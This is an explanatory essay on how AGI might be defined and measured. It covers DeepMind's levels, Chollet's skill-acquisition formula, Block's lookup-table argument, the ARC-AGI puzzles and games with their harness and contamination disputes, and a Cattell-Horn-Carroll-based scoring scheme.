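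The invention of chess seems to me better evidence, if "general" means "more general than other things we know of". Humans have learned to do many things that evolution could not have selected for, and no other animal comes close. That can be true even if we are specialised in many ways. Researchers at Google DeepMind often talk of generality as a matter of degree. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead the company's Gemini models, says the models' reasoning keeps getting more general but they still can't learn from experience.

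### Grading breadth and performance

If generality comes in degrees, a definition needs a scale. Morris and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, made one that rates breadth and performance separately. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including *metacognitive* ones such as learning new skills or knowing when to ask for help. Both kinds can reach any of five levels of performance. Below these is a level 0 for things that aren't AI, such as a calculator.

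| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
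| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None |

The chess engine Stockfish is therefore at the top of the narrow column, while the language models of 2023 are at the bottom of the general one. The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks. On a test of ten tasks, a model that reached the 95th percentile on four but only the 20th on the other six would still be Emerging. If it reached the 55th percentile on six and failed the rest, it would be Competent, provided that six out of ten counts as "most". Morris and colleagues leave the proportion open, but they expect it to be very high, though probably not 100 per cent, since no individual human is good at everything either.

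The scheme helps explain some disagreements about whether a model is AGI, because people may agree about what the model can do but have different levels in mind. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI. Morris and colleagues think Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition fits Emerging AGI, while OpenAI's fits Virtuoso AGI, three levels higher.

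Morris and colleagues also admit that they haven't specified which tasks make up the general range or whether any are compulsory. They proposed no benchmark, so nobody can update the 2023 ratings by looking up a score, although models have improved enormously since. Aguilera Briones adds that there is no agreed procedure for changing the levels or the choice of tests, and that both remain tied to the company that wrote them. A follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), says that existing efforts still don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

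The scheme is also oddly unbalanced, with five levels of performance above zero but only two values for breadth. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that generality "manifests in degrees rather than as a binary property", and that forecasting a system's impact requires specifying how general it is. They propose five degrees, plus a zero for a system that can't do any task in any domain.

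| Degree | What the agent can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one specific task, with no transfer even to closely related domains | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Master a closely related set of tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Succeed in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Succeed in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
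| G.5 | Do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks | None |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, at G.1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a language-model agent from 2024, at G.3. The chess engine Stockfish isn't among their examples, but it belongs at G.1 too. The extra degrees are useful for systems in between, such as a fully self-driving car. Morris and colleagues expect that such a car would count as narrow, like a chess engine, although driving combines route planning, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic rules. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale puts it one degree higher than a chess engine. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) makes a smaller change to Morris and colleagues' scheme, adding a "broad" column between narrow and general for systems that handle diverse tasks across several domains.

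The five degrees have their own problems. To reach G.4, an agent must succeed in a majority of domains, but the number of domains depends on how we divide them up. If law counts as one domain and each board game as a separate one, an agent that plays many board games gets closer to a majority than one that is good at law. The scale also does little to specify how well an agent must perform. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same degree even though the later system is much more capable, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record the difference under other headings, such as the complexity of the goals each can pursue. We would therefore learn more from using both schemes than from using either alone.

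AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, is harder to place. Morris and colleagues class it with Stockfish as a superhuman narrow system, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate G.2 with mastery of several board games. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that plays chess can't play Go. The trained chess player is therefore at G.1, like Stockfish, but the case for placing the learning program that produced it at G.2 is at least as strong.

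## Does skill count, or the ability to learn new skills?

AlphaZero is hard to grade because we could grade either the finished chess player or the program that learned to play. François Chollet (2019), then an engineer at Google, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that intelligence is a property of the learning process. Intelligence produces skill, but a program can also get skill in other ways, so a high score on a fixed task doesn't show how intelligent the program is.

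### Two ways to buy skill

One way to give a program skill is for its programmers to work out in advance what it should do. Noughts and crosses has so few positions that a person could write down the best move for each. A program that followed this list would never lose, but it would not have worked out any of the moves itself. The other way is to supply so much training data that the program has seen something close to every situation it will meet and can repeat what worked.

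Skill gained this way tends to be brittle. One of Chollet's examples is OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. It had trained with only a small fraction of the game's hundred-odd characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. The idea is older than AI. *On the universal definition of intelligence* quotes the psychologist H. Woodrow, who called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity". The paper adds that we tend to call children gifted when they learn fast, rather than when they know many facts.

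### Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

Chollet makes this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that does a given task. Suppose the shortest program that plays a new game well, meaning that it reaches some chosen score, is 1,000 bits long. To play that well, a learner has to get roughly those 1,000 bits from somewhere.

*Priors* are the fraction of the 1,000 bits that a learner has in its starting program before training, so 100 useful bits would make the learner's priors 0.1.

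*Experience* is the relevant information that the learner receives during training and doesn't yet have, again as a fraction of the 1,000 bits. If the learner fails to take in useful information and has to see it again, both times count, so a slow learner's experience can be greater than 1.

*Generalisation difficulty* is how far the test goes beyond the training. The shortest program that handles every training situation perfectly could still do badly in the test, where new situations come up. The generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the 1,000 bits that would still be missing if we had both that program and the learner's starting program. At 0, training and priors supply the whole solution, while near 1 they supply almost none of it.

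With GD for generalisation difficulty, P for priors and E for experience, Chollet's formula is

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ].

Here θ is the level of skill the learner must reach on a task, and ω is the value we place on reaching it. C is a *curriculum*, a course of training that gets the learner to that level, and p(C) is its probability. A learner scores highly if it starts with little knowledge, needs little information, and reaches the required skill in situations that differ a lot from its training.

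Nobody can compute this score exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. Somebody also has to choose the tasks and the values of ω, so the formula doesn't determine how wide the range of tasks should be.

### A fast learner and a slow one

Suppose two programs, each with 100 useful bits built in, learn the new game and reach the same score. The fast learner needs 100 plays and the slow learner needs 10 million, but a measure of skill alone would rate them equally.

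The formula counts information rather than plays. The fast learner takes in the missing 900 bits the first time it sees them, so its experience is 0.9. Suppose the slow learner has to see them eleven times, which makes 9,900 bits and an experience of 9.9. Its 10 million plays also cover many more of the situations in the test, which leaves less to generalise. Say that 100 plays and the built-in knowledge leave 500 of the 1,000 bits missing, while 10 million plays leave 100 missing.

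If the fast learner starts with hand-written rules for playing well, its built-in knowledge rises to 990 bits. It still plays 100 times and reaches the same score, but it has only 10 bits left to learn, and we can suppose that the plays supply half of them. The table sets both ω and θ to 1 and assumes a single curriculum for each learner.

| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
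|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Fast learner with hand-written rules | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Without the rules, the fast learner scores fifty times as high as the slow one. Adding the rules drops its score to half the slow learner's, although it plays no worse than before. This result depends on how much information the rules contain. If they had raised the fast learner's built-in knowledge to only 900 bits, and the plays had again revealed half of the rest, it would have scored 0.05 and stayed ahead.

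The same correction should apply to people, since we have evolved with much built-in knowledge about objects and space. Chollet thinks a fair comparison between humans and machines needs tasks that rely on priors close to the ones humans are born with. He designed the ARC-AGI puzzles this way, though Aguilera Briones sees a risk that they measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

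Chollet also grades systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. The list of moves for noughts and crosses shows no generalisation, because it already covers every position in the game. A system with *local* generalisation handles new cases of a familiar kind, as a spam filter does with emails it has never seen. A system with *broad* generalisation handles situations its makers didn't foresee, across a wide family of related tasks. A fully self-driving car or a robot that could pass the coffee test would need this.

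*Extreme* generalisation is the ability to handle new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered. In 2019 the only examples Chollet knew of were living things, above all humans. A universal system would handle any task, but he doesn't consider that a useful goal. At every grade, it matters whether a situation is new to the developers as well as to the system, because developers can build in a response to anything they foresee.

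### Wang's definition, and what Chollet leaves out

Chollet's formula measures how efficiently a system uses information. He acknowledges that time, energy and computation matter too, but leaves them out. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on agency in living things, proposes a measure that divides the gain in competence by the combined data, energy, development and time it required. It then multiplies the result by a measure of how well the system keeps itself going, which matters more for an animal than for most software.

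Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019), "insufficient" means that the system has limited memory and speed, that new problems can arrive at any moment and need an answer in time, and that nobody restricts what those problems may be about. *A General Theory of Intelligence* justifies making scarcity part of the definition on the grounds that every real system has finite hardware. An ordinary sorting program doesn't qualify as intelligent because its programmer has given it a complete method, and it normally has enough time and memory to carry it out.

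If the fast learner needed a year of computation between plays, its score on Chollet's measure would stay the same, because it would get no new information during that year. But Wang holds that a design that works only with unlimited time avoids the problem that intelligence exists to solve.

The two definitions also treat success differently. In Chollet's formula, a learner gets credit for a task only if it reaches the required skill level. Wang defines intelligence by how a system works and under what conditions, so a system could meet his definition and still fail at much of what it tries. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how we talk about animals and human experts.

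Wang borrows four requirements for a good definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: it should resemble ordinary usage, be exact, lead to fruitful research and be simple. He admits that these conflict and that researchers weigh them differently. His own definition is much simpler than Chollet's. But he says that if intelligence comes in degrees, a definition should help us determine the degree. Chollet's formula does this better, at least in theory.

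### Turing's test and Block's table of replies

Chollet's measure requires us to know how a system got its skill, but the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950 relies only on a machine's replies. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, both in other rooms, for a fixed time such as an hour. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

Judges of whether a machine is intelligent are not very reliable. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block recalls Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about two hundred lines that picks out words like "father" and replies with stock phrases. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. A judge might also reject an intelligent machine just because its style was machine-like.

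So Block gives his opponents a better version, with no judge, in which a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. His counterexample is the machine with the gigantic table of replies, which he thinks would meet this standard without being intelligent.

A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Ned Block imagines a huge team of programmers writing out all the ones in which one party's replies are sensible, and a machine that stores them. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. After the judge responds, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and it repeats this process until the hour is up. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of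 a toaster", because even a clever pun would have been thought of by one of the programmers.

But Block says that if designers equip a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own. That is close to Chollet's distinction between what a system works out and what its makers put in. In Chollet's formula, the table's priors are 1 because its starting program already contains the whole solution. Nothing remains to generalise, so its generalisation difficulty is 0, and so is its score.

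Nobody could build the table, because by Block's own rough estimate an hour's conversation would require 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) calculates the longest test such a machine could pass in principle, given the age of the universe and the time signals need to travel. *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) gives the result as only a few seconds.

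The computer scientist Stuart Shieber therefore argues that a Turing test can rule out memorisation if we accept very strong statistical evidence instead of logical proof. Block replies to the size objection that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what "intelligence" means. Both can be right, because a real machine that converses sensibly for an hour is not using Block's table, even though such a table is logically possible.

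Another option is to remove the time limit, since a table built for a one-hour test has no replies for the second hour. Block points out that people couldn't pass a five-hundred-year test either. He adds that the programmers could keep lengthening the table forever without hearing the questions. That preserves the logical point, but it requires people to foresee every possible conversation, and nobody testing real software has to worry about that.

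In his other example, he imagines a computer that works out your replies by calculating the movements of every particle in your body, and he says that it wouldn't be intelligent. This is harder to accept, because the computer could handle new problems as well as you can without anyone having thought of the answers beforehand, which the table can't do.

The table therefore shows that passing a finite test doesn't prove intelligence if the makers could have prepared for everything in it. It doesn't show that behaviour could never be enough. *Behaviorism and psychologism* goes further, arguing that the table machine's verbal behaviour, not its inner workings, shows its lack of intelligence.

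If a language model's training text included an exam and its answers, the model may be able to recite some of them. Its mark would then partly reflect the ability of whoever wrote the answers, so we need to know what was in the training text to interpret the mark.

### When skill is what matters

Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure for a system whose only purpose is to do a specified task. A hospital buying a program to read X-rays needs to know how often it misses a fracture, not how many X-rays it learned from. Similarly, a regulator assessing the danger of a model needs to know whether it can break into a power company's network. A model that can do so is just as dangerous if it learned slowly and wastefully.

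A more ambitious version of this objection is that a model trained on nearly everything people have written may seldom meet a task that is really new. If only one request in a thousand required it to learn something unfamiliar, how efficiently it learns would hardly affect its users. We also call people intelligent for what they can do now. A doctor who learned medicine slowly but practises it brilliantly would strike most people as intelligent. Similarly, one speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that the whole sprawling notion reduces to it.

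How often a model encounters something new depends on what counts as new. Every contract is different, but local generalisation is enough to draft most of them. A new disease or a new kind of fraud can matter a great deal even though it may account for a tiny share of requests. A model's opponents also have every reason to look for situations it can't handle, as the players who beat OpenAI Five did. Skill at known tasks is therefore a good measure of what a system can do now, but it is a poor predictor of how the system will cope when the tasks change.

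### Learning in the weights and learning in the prompt

Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to a language model's weights so that it predicts real text more accurately. The weights normally stay fixed afterward, but the model can still learn from its *prompt*, the text it receives before it answers. If a user invents a card game, explains the rules in a paragraph and gives three sample hands, the model may play reasonably well, at least while the explanation remains in the text it is reading.

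Chollet's definition credits different kinds of learning depending on what we call the system. He distinguishes an "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" it produces. A skill program can have a working memory for the task at hand but otherwise stays fixed. If we apply this to language models, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished model is its skill program. Learning the card game then only uses working memory, so the definition credits the training procedure. But that procedure learns very slowly, since it uses more text than a person could read in many lifetimes.

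We could also treat the finished model as the learner, with its weights as its priors and the prompt as its experience. It has little experience with the card game, which raises its score, but its priors may be huge. If the game is a variant of rummy, its weights already contained most of what it needed, so it deserves little credit. It would deserve much more if the game shared only abstract features with anything in its training. But nobody can tell by inspecting billions of weights how much they already contain about a new game.

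This second boundary seems more useful for judging a product, because users interact with the finished model, not its training procedure. It is also fairer to a model with fixed weights, which would otherwise seem unable to learn. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* avoids part of the problem by separately measuring how much useful structure a system has and how much it gains per unit of energy spent on learning. A system that has stopped learning scores zero on the second measure, but the paper still counts the structure it has as intelligence.

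## How is learning in unfamiliar tasks tested?

A test of learning needs problems that the test-taker has never seen and a way to measure how much practice the test-taker needs to solve them. The main attempt at such a test is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games that Chollet began in 2019 to go with his definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that he and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now runs it. Each version is meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, and to require no schooling, only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist or that a shape has an inside and an outside.

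### Puzzles on a grid

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair showing an input and its output. The solver isn't told the rule that turns inputs into outputs, but has to work it out from these examples and apply it to a new input. In one public puzzle, the inputs have green lines on a black background, and the outputs are the same except that any black squares that the green lines enclose are yellow. People take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

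Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help, but some puzzles can still be solved without much insight. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples.

Language models did even worse for years. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet reproduced in Willison (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. o3 is a *reasoning model*, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Chollet called the result a surprising and important jump, but noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles.

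ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids and the ten colours. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes the aim as making the test "less brute-forcible". A puzzle may now require the solver to apply several rules in sequence, or to infer from the examples what a coloured shape stands for. People take about 300 seconds on average, instead of 30.

Reasoning models at first scored much lower on the new puzzles than on the old ones, but their scores soon recovered. o3 scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025. By the end of that year, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54 per cent for a system from the company Poetiq that repeatedly refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5 per cent.

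### Hidden puzzles in a familiar format

It is hard to say how much of that rise came from better reasoning. The foundation keeps its official test puzzles secret, so a model can't have memorised the answers unless they leaked. But a developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles in the same format, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the training puzzles cover so much of the range of possible puzzles that few of the secret ones are really unfamiliar.

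The foundation believes that something like this happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. Its published evidence comes from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The examiners had sent the puzzles as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or saying which colour each number stood for, but the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct colours for those numbers.

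This shows that the model had seen a good deal of ARC-AGI material, but not how much the exposure raised its score, because a model could have learned the public colour code from ordinary web pages. Still, by Chollet's formula, a model that has practised on a million similar puzzles gets less credit for the same score than one that hasn't.

A system can also do fairly well on the puzzles without being able to do anything else. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small neural network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44 per cent of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. GPT-4o scored 5 per cent on the test, although it could also write a letter or explain a contract. On ARC-AGI-2, Vakde's network scored 7 per cent. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger reached 13.33 per cent on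 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network. These results are a problem for the test only if we read its scores as a measure of breadth rather than of learning on grid puzzles.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games, of which 110 are hidden. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours and has, at most, five keys, an undo button and a way to select a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. A language model is told little more than that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and how to submit a move.

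One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player has to find out by trial and error which object it controls, what the guards do and what counts as reaching the end. The games wait for the player's move, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make the games different from one another, using a check similar to Kolmogorov complexity. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50 per cent shorter than their separate solutions combined, the games were probably too alike.

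The grid puzzles gave every solver the same few examples. In the games, the player has to gather the information itself, and each move used to do so counts against it. This is much closer to Chollet's definition than counting correct answers.

### Counting moves against people

Ten members of the public tried each game, without instructions or a second attempt. For each level, the baseline is the median number of moves among the people who finished it, or the slower of the two middle results if the number of finishers is even. If *h* is that baseline and *a* is the number of moves the AI system took, the level score is

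S = [min(1.15, h/a)]².

A system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline therefore gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. The limit of 1.15 prevents a lucky shortcut on one level from making up for bad play on other levels. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. Here is an invented example.

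| Level | Weight | Human baseline | AI's moves | Level score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3/15 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| 4 | 4/15 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 6.7 |
| 5 | 5/15 | 40 | Not finished | 0% | 0.0 |
| Game | | | | | 36.7 |

The system finished four of the five levels but scores only about 37 per cent. A system's score on a game is also capped at the combined weight of the levels it finished, here 10/15. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

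The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but it accepted a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. As many as eight could have failed, though for many games six or more succeeded. The baseline also leaves out anyone who didn't finish the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the selection of the games and the squaring in the formula make it plausible that an ordinary person would score well below 100.

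Counting moves also favours a player that thinks for a long time before each one, because a model can write thousands of words of reasoning between moves without adding to its count. The human testers had a soft limit of 20 minutes a game and earned $5 for each game they solved, with no bonus for using fewer moves. It was therefore probably sensible for them to press a key to see what happened.

### From half a per cent to 99.9

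When the games were released, no leading model could play them to any useful extent. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, which the foundation recalculated in April as 0.50 per cent. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16 per cent for the model of that name. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness.

The foundation expected trouble with harnesses, so before the release it hired researchers to build them for three public games and then tested the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent by itself and 97.1 per cent with a harness from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0 per cent with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that much of the skill had come from the people who built the harness, and decided to test every model through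 the same minimal software.

OpenAI argued in July that this decision had a drawback, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent. According to OpenAI, the official harness let the model see its recent moves and some brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every move. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. A frame has 4,096 squares, so at one character per square the record held at most 42 frames, while one level of a public game takes people about 50 moves.

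OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, *compaction*, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on those games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The new score is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 30.16 per cent, because Opus 5 played hidden games and OpenAI ran the new test itself.

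The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, in reply, accepted general settings that OpenAI hadn't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that any paying customer could use. He would still bar any harness that people had made to solve the benchmark or that contained knowledge of its format. He admitted that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought it tolerable if the results included the settings and the cost.

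### The model or the system around it?

The foundation therefore tested Astra in two ways. The *Standard harness* gives every company's model the same interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses the company's own memory features, which for Astra preserve its hidden reasoning and compact long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports results on the hidden games at six levels of reasoning effort.

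| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes from the bottom row that Astra did far better in OpenAI's adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. She also objects to comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, as many press reports did, because the scores come from different harnesses. The comparable figure for Astra is 62.7 per cent.

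Her title is overstated, though. Sol had very similar memory features in OpenAI's July experiment and reached only 38.3 per cent. The games were different, but that probably doesn't explain most of the gap to 99.9. Astra also improved enormously on Sol within the Standard harness. So the newer model and the memory features both contribute a great deal.

In the Standard column, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little, which may help explain the gap. With private reasoning switched off, the model may have done its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness carries forward. At the low setting, it would have done some of that thinking privately and lost it. This is a guess, but it fits OpenAI's account of what went wrong with Sol.

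Which score to prefer depends on what counts as part of the system. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness, because it provides all the information a player needs and leaves the model to write down what matters. But the human testers didn't have to write anything down, because they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. Someone who forgot this after every move might well play badly without being unintelligent. If a harness restores that kind of memory and contains nothing about the games, it seems fair to count it as part of the system. The Duke harness is different because people designed it with particular games in mind.

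Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites critics who complain that rival developers have no access to the adapter. This can be true even if the settings meet Chollet's condition of being open to all customers, because a rival can pay to use OpenAI's model with these features and still be unable to add them to its own. A more serious drawback is that examiners can't read the reasoning the adapter preserves, though they can read the notes Astra keeps in the Standard harness, which record objects, positions and planned moves in a terse, algebra-like notation.

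### What a high score leaves open

In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Once a leading model has worked out the rules of a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Astra's efficiency surprised the foundation, which had expected AI systems to go on needing far more exploration than people even when they solved a game.

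The run that scored 99.9 per cent was expensive, though. It cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games in the set, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus the $5 for a success. The comparison is rough because most of the testers' pay was for their time. But a measure based on moves leaves out computation, which Wang would count.

Training aimed at the format is harder to rule out. The foundation published only 25 games and made the hidden ones unlike them, so that nobody could prepare just by practising on the public games. A developer could still generate thousands of games with coloured grids, unexplained rules and rising levels, and train a model on those. The foundation acknowledges this and tries to discount such preparation "to the extent possible", but outsiders can't check what a company trained its model on.

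The foundation's routine safeguards wouldn't catch training on lookalikes either. ARC Prize requires companies to delete the test data that passes through their servers, and it monitors the gap between a model's public and hidden scores for signs that hidden tasks have leaked. But training on lookalikes could raise both scores together. The gap is also hard to interpret because the foundation's paper describes the hidden games as significantly harder than the public ones, while its current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the hidden set it uses for leading models.

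The foundation chooses tasks that people find easy and current AI finds hard, so a score near zero at release is partly a result of the selection. Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 per cent even though it could already write working software. Closing such a gap is real progress, but there may be other gaps that nobody has yet turned into a test.

Some commentators took Astra's score as a sign that AGI had arrived, but ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI" and that it had warned from the start against treating a saturated benchmark as proof. Its reasons are that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and everything takes place on one small grid. A system that learns such games quickly might still do poorly in a job where the goal is vague and other people keep changing the situation.

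The foundation is considering how its next tests could evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Case and Danger already refer to an ARC-AGI-4 devoted to open-ended innovation, though the foundation has said only that it is exploring these questions. Success at open-ended innovation would be better evidence of general intelligence, because the system would have to find a goal worth pursuing as well as a way to reach it. It would also be much harder to score, because nobody can define a good invention in advance the way a game's designer can define winning and count the moves.

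## Which abilities must a system have, and how evenly?

ARC-AGI mostly tests one ability, working out unfamiliar rules. A system could do this very well and still be unable to remember yesterday's conversation. Some researchers therefore define general intelligence by listing the abilities that make up human cognition and requiring a system to have all of them. They take their lists from psychologists, who have been classifying human abilities for more than a century.

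### The psychologists' map

The best-known list of abilities is *Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory*, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It comes mainly from factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together. If several hundred people take forty short tests, for example, those who know many words will tend to know many historical facts too, but may be no better than average at rotating shapes in their heads. Psychologists take each group of tests as a sign of an underlying ability.

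The theory has three layers. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as memory span, form the bottom layer, and broad ones, such as reasoning about new problems, form the middle. A single general factor at the top accounts for much of the correlation between test scores. Most major IQ tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow this scheme, explicitly or not.

### Ten domains, ten points each

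*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence into a score for machines. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory, is one of the paper's 33 authors. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Physical skills don't count. Economic value doesn't either, because a product like the iPhone can earn billions of dollars without being intelligent. The standard is what one well-educated person can typically do, so a system doesn't need the combined knowledge of all well-educated people.

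The score has ten domains, each worth 10 points.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit won't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
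| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently, without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The weights are equal because nobody knows which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, skill at reasoning about new problems strongly predicts performance on other cognitive tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues see no guarantee that this holds for AI systems. They accept that other weights could be reasonable.

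Each domain consists of narrower abilities worth a few points at most. Many of the tests are also taken by people. A system gets full marks for science if it would earn the top grade in advanced American school exams in two of physics, chemistry and biology. It gets full marks for induction if it reaches the 90th percentile of people on Raven's matrices, which are patterns with a missing piece. In a test of adaptation, it sorts cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning, and learns only whether each choice was right. One question about other people's minds is whether a shopper who takes a can of crisps to the till is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy.

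The storage tests are designed to prevent a system from passing just because it still has the material in front of it. The examiner presents a 3,000-word story, some faces with names, or an invented cipher. After the system has had 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the examiner opens a new session with internet search and other external tools switched off, and asks about the material.

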